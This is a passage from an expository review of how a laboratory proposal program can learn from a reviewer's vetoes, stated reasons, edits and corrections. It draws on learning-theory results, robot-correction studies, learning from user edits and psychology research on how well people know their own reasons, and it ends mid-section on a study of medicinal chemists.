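Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, show how much naming a feature can help. In a laboratory version of their example, the reviewer has an endless checklist, and every experiment either breaks or satisfies each item. The reviewer vetoes exactly those experiments that break one particular item, and the program doesn't know which item that is.

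With named features, the program predicts approval for every experiment until the first veto, each time citing an experiment that breaks no constraint. The reviewer names the item with that veto, and the program makes no further mistakes. Its *worst-case mistake bound*, the largest number of wrong predictions that any sequence of experiments can force, is 1.

If the reviewer answers only yes or no, there is no finite bound on the number of wrong predictions the program can make when the list of possible constraints is infinite. Each experiment can violate half of the constraints still under suspicion, and the reviewer's answer can be the opposite of whatever the program predicts. Half of an infinite list is still infinite, so the wrong predictions can continue forever.

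The contrast is much smaller when the list of possible objections is finite. If the program always predicts the answer that most of the remaining candidates imply, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so with 1,000 candidates it would make at most nine mistakes. Bare vetoes may therefore still be useful in a real laboratory, but the infinite gap shows that a reason becomes more valuable as the number of possible objections grows.

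The result also assumes that the teacher always names the right feature. Bar Oz and colleagues then allow wrong labels or wrong features in up to k rounds. Their simplest remedy restarts the learner whenever it makes more mistakes than it could with a perfect teacher. If the learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, it now makes at most (k + 1)d + k. For d = 5 and k = 10, that is 65 mistakes.

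They prove that no algorithm can do much better on every problem. For some problems with the same d and k, any algorithm can be forced to make at least 43 mistakes. This rules out a general *no-regret guarantee*, under which mistakes in excess of the teacher's own errors would become a negligible share of the rounds. Learners that use only labels do have such a guarantee if the problem has a finite mistake bound.

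The proof uses an artificial teacher whose reasons reveal nothing beyond the labels until the learner has collected d of them for the same cited case. A wrong label can create a false precedent, and the learner must make d mistakes before it can tell that the reasons given against that precedent are worthless. Each reason a chemist gives is usually informative on its own, so this worst case is probably far from a normal review.

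Results are better for the original model with m groups. The method in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) adopts a named feature only after more than s separate cases support it, where s is the largest number of errors that could point to the same feature. The method in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) adopts every named feature at once and deletes a precedent once it has too many conditions. With five groups, ten errors and s = 2, the bound is 360 mistakes for the first method and 70 for the second.

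Even so, adopting reasons at once seems riskier for a laboratory. These models assume that new cases keep arriving whatever the learner believes, so a false rule soon leads to a visible mistake. A laboratory program chooses its own proposals, so if it avoids a salt needlessly, it may never propose the experiment that would reveal the error.

### How TRACE tests a named constraint

Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, treat a named constraint as a suggestion that the program must test before adopting it. Their algorithm, TRACE, starts with no adopted constraints and repeats these steps:

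1. It picks a candidate constraint, starting with any that the user's replies have named.
2. It generates outputs that satisfy the candidate and everything adopted so far.
3. It shows these outputs to the user one after another, up to a fixed number, normally 15.
4. If a reply contradicts the constraints under test, it drops the candidate. If no reply does, it adopts the candidate.

The possible sequences of adopted constraints form a tree, which gives the method its name.

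In one run, a simulated user wanted TV sports programmes from the 1980s. TRACE first tested "movie". The user replied that the recommendations were not all TV shows, not exclusively about sport and not from the 1980s. This contradicted "movie", so TRACE dropped it after one round and had three named constraints to test. Each went 15 rounds without a contradiction, so TRACE adopted all three and returned three suitable programmes after 46 rounds.

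A reply can be negative without contradicting the candidate. If TRACE is testing "comedy", the reply "I did not want a comedy" contradicts it, while "I also wanted something from the 1990s" only adds another constraint to test later.

Repeating the rounds protects against false constraints that survive a few of them by chance. If each output has a 20% chance of producing a contradiction, a false constraint survives one round 80% of the time, five rounds 33% of the time and 15 rounds about 4% of the time.

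### What the bounds in H and K/p_ext mean

Li and colleagues compare two versions of TRACE. One ignores the names in the replies and picks candidates at random, and the other tests named constraints first. Both use the same check for contradictions.

Let H be the number of candidate constraints, K the number that the user applies and δ the permitted chance of failure. The random version has to come across each applied constraint by luck, so its limit on the number of tests grows with H:

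tests without names = H × ln(2K/δ)

The other version depends on p_ext, the minimum chance that an informative reply names an applied constraint the program hasn't found yet. Its limit doesn't contain H:

tests with names = (64/p_ext) × (K + ln(4/δ))

Each test may take several outputs, and the number per test is larger when false constraints are harder to expose.

The formulas describe how the work grows, but they give little information about short lists. With three applied constraints and a permitted failure chance of 10%, the first formula gives 246 tests for 60 candidates. If half of the informative replies name a new constraint, the second gives 857 tests for a list of any length, so its number is smaller only beyond about 200 candidates.

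The second bound also requires every name to be correct and every false candidate to be incompatible with what the user really wants. Decades satisfy the second condition, since a film from the 1980s can't also be from the 1990s.

Laboratory constraints usually don't conflict with one another. A recipe at 25 °C with an ordinary salt, a short glovebox session and a new composition satisfies all four of the electrolyte's constraints, whichever one the reviewer applies. The K/p_ext bound therefore doesn't cover this case.

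TRACE's test would also be weak here. Suppose the program tests the rule "never use the scarce salt" by proposing recipes with ordinary salts. The reviewer approves them and has no reason to add that the scarce salt would have been fine. After 15 approvals, the program adopts a rule that the reviewer doesn't apply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a user who only mentions missing requirements may never contradict a bad constraint. A follow-up that breaks only the named constraint would be a better test, because an approval would refute the constraint.

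### What names added in the experiments

The main test, RecMovie, is a recommendation task with 36 candidate constraints. A simulated user has preferences about some of type, period, genre and age restriction. The program recommends three titles at a time, and the user replies with sentences built from templates. Over 100 runs, TRACE returned a fully suitable list 51% of the time when the user did not name the violated constraint and 90% of the time when the user did.

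The gain varied widely between tasks. Naming the violated constraint raised success from 84% to 100% in a twenty-questions game, and from 14% to 100% in a task that required five-line poems with syllable counts the program had to discover.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of candidates in the code-breaking game Mastermind. The program had to find the colours in three positions, and the replies showed whether each guessed colour was in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent. There were always three constraints, but adding colours lengthened the list of candidates. The table shows the average number of candidates TRACE tested, out of at most 80, and how often it succeeded.

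| Candidates | Tests without names | Tests with names | Success without names | Success with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 29.4 | 6.8 | 98% | 100% |
| 45 | 45.4 | 10.5 | 88% | 100% |
| 60 | 50.8 | 18.1 | 74% | 99% |

The number of tests still rises with the number of colours when the replies contain names, even though H doesn't appear in the second formula. Presumably a guess is less likely to reveal a correct colour when there are more to choose from, which lowers p_ext.

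Success without names also depended on allowing up to 80 tests. In a separate comparison with 18 candidates and a limit of 15 tests, the success rate was 54% without names and 99% with them.

TRACE used many more replies than a laboratory reviewer would give. In its normal RecMovie setting with named constraints, the user had to judge an average of about 61 lists per run. When Li and colleagues limited it to 20 lists and shortened each test to five, success fell to 73%. With a limit of 60, it was 86%. Language models that received the same named constraints but didn't test them reached at most 42% with the 20-list limit and 48% with the 60-list limit.

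Cutting each test to a single list reduced the average to 4.4 rounds of feedback and still gave 65% success. Giving TRACE up to two of the user's real constraints beforehand raised success under the 20-list limit from 73% to 90% and nearly halved the number of rounds.

Knowing the constraints doesn't guarantee an acceptable proposal. Li and colleagues tested TRACE on travel planning, using two language models to write the plans. With the first model, TRACE adopted all the user's constraints in 84% of cases, but only 16% of the final plans passed every check. With the second, the figures were 86% and 90%. A laboratory program could likewise learn every rule and still write a protocol that doesn't work.

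### Runs with false and missing reasons

To simulate unreliable reasons, Li and colleagues replaced some of the named constraints in RecMovie with wrong ones of the same type, such as the wrong decade. They compared TRACE with programs that adopted every named constraint immediately. The table gives the best of three such programs.

| Share of false names | TRACE | Immediate adoption |
|---|---|---|
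| 0% | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Testing clearly helped, but false names don't explain the whole difference between 60% and 8%. Immediate adoption succeeded only 23% of the time even before Li and colleagues added false names. Those programs usually listed all of the user's real constraints, along with others that didn't belong. It is fairer to say that false names reduced TRACE's success rate by a third and immediate adoption's by about two thirds.

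The experiment also favored TRACE in one respect, because the false names affected only which candidates it tested, while the check for contradictions still used the original replies. A reviewer who gives the wrong reason for one veto may repeat it for the next, and the mistake would then affect both the choice of candidates and the check for contradictions. This matters in practice because people do give inaccurate reasons for their own decisions.

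Missing reasons did much less damage. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the replies with empty text, the share of runs in which the user accepted at least one list fell only from 95% to 93%. With 70% of the replies missing, it was 87%. The simulated user repeated the same complaint until TRACE fixed it, so a complaint lost once usually reached TRACE later. Missing replies would do more damage with a reviewer who explains an objection once and then only clicks "reject".

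### When a language model reads the reasons

In the main experiments, TRACE read the replies with fixed rules, which was possible because the sentences came from templates. Li and colleagues also tried a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in two roles.

The model helped when it only extracted suggestions. The share of runs with at least one accepted list was 57% with random candidates, 74% with the model's suggestions and 95% with those from the fixed rules. The model made results worse when it had to decide whether a reply contradicted the constraints under test. Without names, the share of suitable final lists fell from 51% to 12%, and to 8% when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

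This difference makes sense because a bad suggestion wastes one test, but a missed contradiction can lead TRACE to adopt a false constraint, and a false alarm makes it discard a true one.

The wording of the replies may have caused some of the mistakes. In RecMovie, "the recommendations are not from the 80s" means that the user wants movies from the 1980s. The instructions for extracting suggestions explained this convention, but those for finding contradictions did not. A stronger model with better instructions would probably make fewer mistakes. But laboratory comments can be just as ambiguous. "Not with dry solvent" could mean that the solvent must not be dry, or that the reviewer objects to wasting dry solvent on this experiment.

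A laboratory can reduce the risk by showing the reviewer its interpretation, for example "no flammable solvent above 40 °C", and asking for confirmation before the program uses it as a rule.

### Why 51% against 90% doesn't measure the value of a reason

Besides the veto, the version of TRACE without names received information from the text of each reply about whether the reply contradicted the constraints under test. Suppose it is testing "comedy" and the user rejects a list of comedies because they are from the wrong decade. TRACE receives the information that the reply doesn't contradict "comedy". With only a "no", it couldn't determine whether the genre or the decade was wrong. The 51% is therefore probably too high an estimate for bare vetoes.

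Its random choice of candidates has the opposite effect. An efficient yes-or-no search could find three applied constraints among 60 with about 20 answers if the program could build any proposal. That isn't possible in Mastermind, where each position holds only one colour, so the 20 answers aren't directly comparable with the 50.8 and 18.1 tests in the table. But some of the gap between 50.8 and 18.1 comes from comparing a guided search with a random one.

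Since these two effects work in opposite directions, the experiments don't show how much a reason would improve a well-designed search that uses vetoes alone. The users were also programs, whose feedback reflected their preferences without error, used fixed phrases and was unaffected by fatigue.

No study with human experimenters seems to have directly compared explained and unexplained vetoes. In the closest laboratory case, described by Mansouri and colleagues, AI agents chose a research question about quantum spins in diamond and then tested their answer with real measurements. Another AI agent, called the principal investigator, reviewed their proposals and rejected 75 of them over about 30 hours, giving written criticism. No comparison group received rejections without criticism.

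Even with criticism, the agents kept returning to the same ideas, and the reviewer accepted nothing in the first 17 batches. A few ideas accounted for 52 of the 56 proposals the agents generated from scratch before a manager agent listed those ideas and told the proposing agents to avoid them. The next nine proposals covered seven new directions. Several things could have contributed to this change, but it suggests that a written reason may have little effect until someone turns it into an explicit instruction for the next proposal.

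The proposal that finally succeeded came from a rejected one. The principal investigator chose the rejected proposal as the best starting point and explained what was wrong with it. A new group of agents then replaced its approximation with an exact treatment of the pulse sequences, and the reviewer accepted the revision.

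## Letting the reviewer edit the experiment or show an acceptable one

A reviewer can also revise a rejected proposal. Suppose the reviewer of the electrolyte recipe changes only the temperature, from 80 °C to 60 °C, and approves the result. The program can then learn from both the veto of the original and the approval of the edited version.

The edited recipe still uses the reserved salt (B), needs more glovebox hours than are free (C) and repeats a composition that the laboratory has already measured (D). The reviewer approved it anyway, so B, C and D don't apply, and the heated solvent (A) is the only possible cause of the veto. In general, an approved edit rules out every candidate constraint that the new version still breaks, so the cause must be among those that only the original broke.

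The edit also makes A more precise. The new recipe still heats a flammable solvent, so the reviewer can't object to all heating. The highest acceptable temperature is between 60 and 80 °C, and two more yes-or-no answers would narrow this to a five-degree range.

### How an edit compares with a stated reason

Naming A as the decisive reason left 1.91 bits of uncertainty about the four constraints and a 42% chance of another veto if the program then lowered the temperature. After the edit, the program has no uncertainty about the four constraints and already has an approved recipe.

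The best follow-up the program could choose yielded 0.99 bits, because the program had to guess what to change and the reviewer does not. If the reviewer repairs exactly the constraints that apply, each combination of applied constraints produces a different edit, so the edit removes all 2.99 bits that remained after the veto. Naming the first applied constraint in a fixed order removed 1.53 bits on average.

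Many edits will have to change more than the temperature, because there is only a 35% chance that A is the sole objection. If both A and B apply, the reviewer has to lower the temperature and replace the salt.

A short comment giving the reason is more informative than an edit when the same edit could fix several problems. Lowering the temperature, for example, could address a flammable solvent, a salt that breaks down when hot and a seal that might leak. Only A is on the program's list here, but if all three were, the comment would distinguish between them and the edit wouldn't.

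### What the program has to assume

The edit has to be minimal. Suppose the reviewer lowers the temperature and also replaces the salt as a precaution. The edited version no longer breaks B, so approving it doesn't rule B out. A has a probability of 0.77 and B of 0.38, and 1.33 bits of uncertainty remain. A program that assumed a minimal edit would conclude that both constraints apply and would avoid the salt unnecessarily. It could check by resubmitting the recipe with the original salt at 60 °C.

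The reviewer also has to leave out changes of taste. Someone who opens a recipe to fix the temperature may also adjust the stirring speed out of habit. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a similar problem when they used the language model GPT-4 to simulate a user. When asked to edit a text, it always made changes, even if the text already met its preferences. They fixed this by first asking whether the text was satisfactory and requesting an edit only if it wasn't. A laboratory can do the same by recording the veto before it opens the recipe for editing. The reviewer may still make unnecessary changes to a vetoed recipe, so the form could ask which changes were essential.

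Approval of the edited recipe rules out B, C and D only if the reviewer has checked the whole recipe. A reviewer who has just corrected the temperature may look only at that line. Before the edit, there was a 42% chance that at least one of B, C and D applied. If the reviewer would miss such a problem half the time, approval lowers that chance only to 27%. The screen should therefore show the whole edited recipe, list the candidate constraints it still breaks and include a separate approval step.

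An edit can also introduce a new problem. If the reviewer lowers the temperature from 80 °C to 60 °C and the salt won't dissolve, the reviewer may have to replace the salt too, even though it was acceptable at 80 °C. The program would then receive two changes and might wrongly attribute the original veto to the salt. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), which is about robots, builds on earlier methods by interpreting a person's corrections as a connected sequence. Similarly, a laboratory could record the order of the changes and treat only the final version as approved.

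Finally, an acceptable version has to exist, and the reviewer has to be able to find it. If the form requires an edit when there is no good one, the reviewer may reluctantly approve a flawed version, and the program will wrongly rule out the constraints that version breaks.

### Attributing a correction to one feature

Robotics researchers have studied what to learn from a correction that changes several things at once. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which includes work that Bajcsy and others published in 2018, a person pushes a robot arm while it carries a cup. The robot scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's angle and its height above the table. After a push, it estimates the path the person wanted and adjusts each weight:

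new weight = old weight + α × (feature value on the corrected path − feature value on the planned path)

The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. Someone who pushes the cup down may also tilt it by accident, and the robot then learns that tilting is desirable. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that adjusts only the weight of the feature that changed most. They simulated a clumsy user who tended to pull the cup towards their body while lowering it. This user had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it adjusted every weight, and at 3.56 when it adjusted one at a time. The two rules worked equally well for a simulated user who made no mistakes.

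Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. When both the height and the angle were wrong, adjusting one weight at a time brought the robot's weights closer to the intended ones. When only the height was wrong, the weights did not differ significantly overall between the two rules. The robot still learned the cup's angle better when one weight was adjusted at a time, but adjusting all the weights together led to a more accurate height.

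The single-feature rule may not suit a laboratory. The robot's features were all on a common scale, but there is no obvious way to compare a drop of 20 °C with a change of salt. The robot also received many pushes during one task, so a person could correct the height with one push and the angle with a later one. A reviewer may edit a recipe only once, and a program that ignored the smaller change could miss a real objection. Asking the reviewer which changes were necessary seems safer.

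### Corrections that give only a direction

A reviewer may know that 80 °C is too hot without knowing what temperature would be safe. They can then give a *directional correction*, which specifies the direction of a change but not its size. "Lower the temperature" points to A, but it doesn't rule out B, C or D, because the reviewer hasn't approved a new version.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use such corrections to teach a robot a safety limit. The robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again, a method called model predictive control (MPC). Its plan must satisfy a constraint of this form:

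φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0

Each φ is a feature of the plan, such as one that depends on the robot's position. The r weights θ are unknown, and each possible set of weights is a candidate constraint. The robot starts with a permitted range for every weight and learns as follows:

1. It picks weights from the centre of the remaining possibilities and plans with them.
2. The person watches and, if the motion looks risky, indicates a direction.
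3. The robot discards every set of weights for which a move in that direction would have made the plan worse, counting both the cost of the task and the closeness to the safety limit.
4. It also discards every set for which the plan was already unsafe, because people usually intervene before the robot crosses the limit.

The centre in step 1 is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. A cut through this point removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, whichever direction the person gives. Suppose the acceptable weights include a small ball of volume v, and the region starts with volume V. Xie and colleagues prove that the robot reaches acceptable weights within this number of corrections, rounded up:

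ln(v/V) / ln(1 − 1/r)

For a simulated two-jointed arm with five unknown weights, the formula gives a maximum of 69 corrections, and the robot needed 25 to 30. In a simpler simulation with a pendulum, the method needed about 12 corrections on average, while a comparison method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240. This shows how misleading it can be to treat size as exact. It doesn't show that size is useless, because the comparison method was the paper's own adaptation of earlier work.

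The guarantee holds only if the true weights lie inside the starting ranges. If they don't, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of those ranges. The program therefore checks whether its final estimate is very close to an edge and, if so, reports that the starting ranges were probably wrong. In a pendulum test with ranges that excluded the true weights, it stopped after the seventh correction. A wrong correction is harder to detect, because it can cut away the true weights and leave the estimate in the middle of the original ranges.

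### Fifteen people correcting robots

Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 participants from Arizona State University. Each participant played two computer games ten times each, using keys to give directions. In one they taught a drone to fly through a gate, and in the other they taught a robot arm to reach through a slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up. They then had five attempts each at teaching a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving, with at most 15 corrections per attempt.

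| Task | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Drone game | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm game | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring with a real arm | 84.0% | 6.88 |

Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. In one drone trial, the user mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and couldn't recover. Xie and colleagues suggest allowing some slack in each cut, or using a statistical test to remove likely mistakes first.

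The robots also learned the limit only where people had corrected them. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so it kept flying too high and learned where the top edge was but not the bottom. It would have crashed if given a target below the gate. Similarly, a laboratory program that only proposes temperatures that are too high would learn an upper limit but not the temperature below which the salt stops dissolving.

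The method would need changes before a laboratory could use it. It assumes that a person intervenes while the plan is still safe, but a veto means the proposal has already broken a constraint. Step 4 would have to be reversed, so that it discards the weights that make the vetoed proposal acceptable. Step 3 would need a new formula, because the current one takes the logarithm of the remaining safety margin, which has to be positive. The proof doesn't cover either change.

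For a single temperature, a laboratory can manage without all this by repeatedly halving the possible range, as it would with plain yes-or-no answers.

### Choosing from several acceptable experiments

A reviewer who doesn't want to edit the experiment can point to a different one that would be acceptable. This gives the laboratory something to run, but it may reveal little about the reason for the veto. If the chosen experiment breaks none of A, B, C and D, its approval rules out none of them as a reason for the veto, and all 2.99 bits of uncertainty remain.

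Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, let an expert choose each experiment from a short list. The program first finds the experiment with the highest score, as in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. It then looks for alternatives that also score well but differ from the first and from one another, stopping where more variety would lower the predicted value too much. The expert sees each option's score and range of likely results before choosing. In simulations, the method did about as well as standard Bayesian optimisation when the user had no knowledge.

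The variety makes it easier to choose but harder to learn from the choice. If two recipes differ in salt, solvent and temperature, the choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. The options the expert doesn't choose may also be acceptable.

After a veto, the program could instead offer four versions of the electrolyte, each repairing just one of A, B, C and D. There is about a two-in-three chance that exactly one constraint applies, and then exactly one version is acceptable. If the reviewer chooses it, that gives the program as much information about the four constraints as a minimal edit would. If none of the four is acceptable, the reviewer has more than one objection, or one that isn't on the list.

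People who design their own alternatives may already do something like this. Savage and del Rio Chanona cite a study of semiconductor processing in which experts often changed one or two variables at a time. The researchers suspected that this habit slowed the later stages of optimisation, but it is ideal for explaining a veto because it produces close contrast pairs.

### What happened with revised texts

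The best-known tests of contrast pairs come from language research. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without making unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised reviews did worse on the other set, while those trained on both did well on both. A classifier might learn from the originals that horror films get bad reviews, but two reviews of the same horror film with opposite verdicts contradict that.

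Later tests were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) studied a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found that edited pairs had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*). Joshi and He (2022) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The pairs help a model recognise the features that people changed, but they can discourage it from using other relevant features that nobody changed.

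A rejection model trained on edited experiments could develop the same blind spot. Suppose reviewers nearly always make a recipe acceptable by lowering the temperature. The solvent is then the same in the rejected and approved versions, so the model may learn to ignore it, even though the reviewers object to heat only when the solvent is flammable. The program should keep ordinary approvals and vetoes in its training data, and store the whole recipe with each edit instead of only the line that changed.

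### Learning from many edits

An edit can show what was wrong with one proposal, but to reduce the number of edits over a campaign, the program also has to work out when each lesson applies. In the method of Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, a language model writes a short description, after each substantial edit, of the preference that might explain it. For a new task, the program retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks, combines them and follows the result.

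They tested the method on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the source of the text, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. Compared with no learning, the method cut total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. But the summaries still needed about five times as much editing as when the program was given the true preferences. In a small check, three people edited texts according to assigned preferences. They left 60% of the method's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preferences.

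Two simpler methods learned one general preference for all texts, and for summaries they led to 20% to 35% more editing than no learning. A laboratory program would make the same mistake if it learned "use lower temperatures" from the electrolyte and applied it to water-based recipes. Written descriptions have the advantage that the reviewer can read and correct them.

Reviewers may also fix only part of what is wrong. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compared complete edits with partial ones, using simulated users on the same kinds of tasks. One method trained a language model to imitate the edited text, and another trained it assuming only that the edited text was better than the original. A third chose among models trained in different ways, learning during use which one led to the least editing. The table shows the average amount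 of editing in the final test, relative to text length, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, complete edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, complete edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer it to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Choose between models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

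For summaries, imitating the edited text helped a lot when the edits were complete but hardly at all when they were partial. A model that learned only that the edited text was better did well with partial edits, but on summaries with complete edits this method was worse than no training. Choosing between models avoided the worst results, though it wasn't always best. The training used 10,000 to 20,000 edits per task, far more than a laboratory reviewer could supply.

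The distinction between "better" and "good enough" matters more for a laboratory than the particular numbers. If the reviewer changes 80 °C to 60 °C but doesn't approve the edited experiment, the edit shows only that 60 °C is an improvement, so B, C and D remain possible objections.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, make the same cautious assumption about robots, using 876 corrections from 120 people. They treat the corrected motion as more acceptable than the one it replaced, but not necessarily the best possible. These comparisons were particularly useful for working out the person's goal. The moments before a person stepped in were also informative, especially for predicting corrections. A program that gradually raises the temperature until it gets a veto could likewise learn from the last approved proposals, which were probably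 the closest to the limit.

The reviewer may have chosen 60 °C in the electrolyte edit as a safe round number, and 70 °C might also be acceptable and give a better result. The program should keep 60 °C as an approved setting and ask about higher temperatures if the predicted gain justifies the question.

### When to ask for an edit

An edit is most useful when the reviewer can see a small change that would make the experiment acceptable, especially if the proposal breaks many constraints. Editing also suits reviewers who find it easier to fix a recipe than to state the rule behind the change. It takes more effort than clicking "reject", so it makes most sense when the laboratory would want to run the edited version.

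A reason is more useful than an edit when the objection depends on something outside the recipe. If the reviewer replaces the reserved salt, the program learns that the salt was a problem but not that the problem may be temporary, which it would learn from a "strategy" code. The glovebox conflict may require only a different day, not a change to the recipe, so the reviewer can fix it only if the form includes the schedule.

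Sometimes no edit would make the proposal acceptable, for example because the laboratory has decided to stop developing liquid electrolytes. The form should let the reviewer say so and indicate whether the refusal covers this solvent, all liquid electrolytes or the entire campaign.

If the reviewer would refuse even a version that repaired A, B, C and D, the reason must be missing from the program's list, because that version would satisfy every constraint on it. The missing reason is enough to explain the veto, so A, B, C and D return to their prior probabilities. The program should then stop proposing variations and add the new constraint to its list.

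## Checking whether the stated reason is the one that applied

A reviewer can be right to veto an experiment and still give a reason that misleads the program. Suppose the reviewer vetoes the electrolyte and chooses the code "safety", which the program takes to mean A (the heated solvent). The reason could mislead in four ways:

- *Incomplete:* The reviewer objects to A but also to B (the reserved salt). If the program only lowers the temperature, it will get another veto.
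- *Too coarse:* The reviewer objects only to heating the solvent overnight, but the program stops heating flammable solvents altogether.
- *Mistaken:* The reviewer sincerely blames the heat, but would have approved the same recipe with an ordinary salt.
- *Convenient:* The reviewer thinks the experiment is pointless, but "safety" is quick to enter and nobody will argue with it.

An incomplete reason is still true, so the program can adopt it and keep looking for other objections. If the reason is too broad, the program needs to narrow it. The program should drop a reason that was mistaken or merely convenient, because the reviewer will go on approving experiments that the reason would rule out. Those approvals don't show whether the reason was mistaken or convenient, but a designer can do more to prevent convenient reasons, for example by adding a code for "not worth doing".

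### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

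Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a decision by considering what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application from a would-be counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. A separate group, who never read the application, guessed what the effects would be.

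The table shows how closely the participants' reports matched the real effects and the outsiders' guesses. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Rating | Reports and real effects | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count. For the other ratings, their reports bore little relation to the real effects but closely resembled the guesses of people who had made no such judgement.

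There are several objections to this work. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics have complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined which mental processes people can't report. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that the participants had some access to their reasons.

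Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, add that early studies assumed everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40% of their own participants did. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, the reported weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights that best explained the choices in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

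The participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who saw all of those choices and earned money for accuracy. This difference is hard to explain if people only guess at their own reasons as an outsider would. The participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had ignored all but the most important one.

A reviewer's stated reasons deserve some trust when they concern a recipe's temperature, salt and glovebox hours, because checking these is much like comparing homes by size and kitchen quality. Stated reasons deserve less trust when the real influence isn't on the form or doesn't sound scientific, such as the proposal's place in the queue. Reviewers who give the wrong reason will probably also favour respectable ones, whereas the false names in Li and colleagues' tests of TRACE were arbitrary.

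### Explaining a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported noticing later, they detected at most 26%. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Some people justified their choice with a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so the explanations weren't all invented.

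Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards suggested participants had really missed the swap and weren't just too polite to mention it. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found a similar effect with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Researchers have since extended the method to investments and pensions, according to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

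These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they didn't make, but not that people's explanations of their real choices are usually false. Attractiveness is also a matter of taste, while a reviewer can look up a solvent's boiling point. A chemist would presumably notice a swapped recipe sooner than a swapped face, although nobody seems to have tested this.

The experiments suggest two precautions. The program should ask for a reason at the time of the veto, with the exact proposal on the screen, because a reviewer looking back at an old decision might fluently explain a decision they never made. It also shouldn't treat a confident or detailed reason as more reliable. When Johansson and colleagues had three people rate the explanations without knowing which followed a swap, those that did and those that didn't were rated no differently for confidence, detail or emotion.

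### What nineteen chemists said and did

A study in drug discovery used a task closer to a laboratory review. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists at Novartis to look through about 4,000 small molecules and select those they would be willing to develop further. The chemists received the molecules in eight batches over two months, then completed a questionnaire about how they had chosen.

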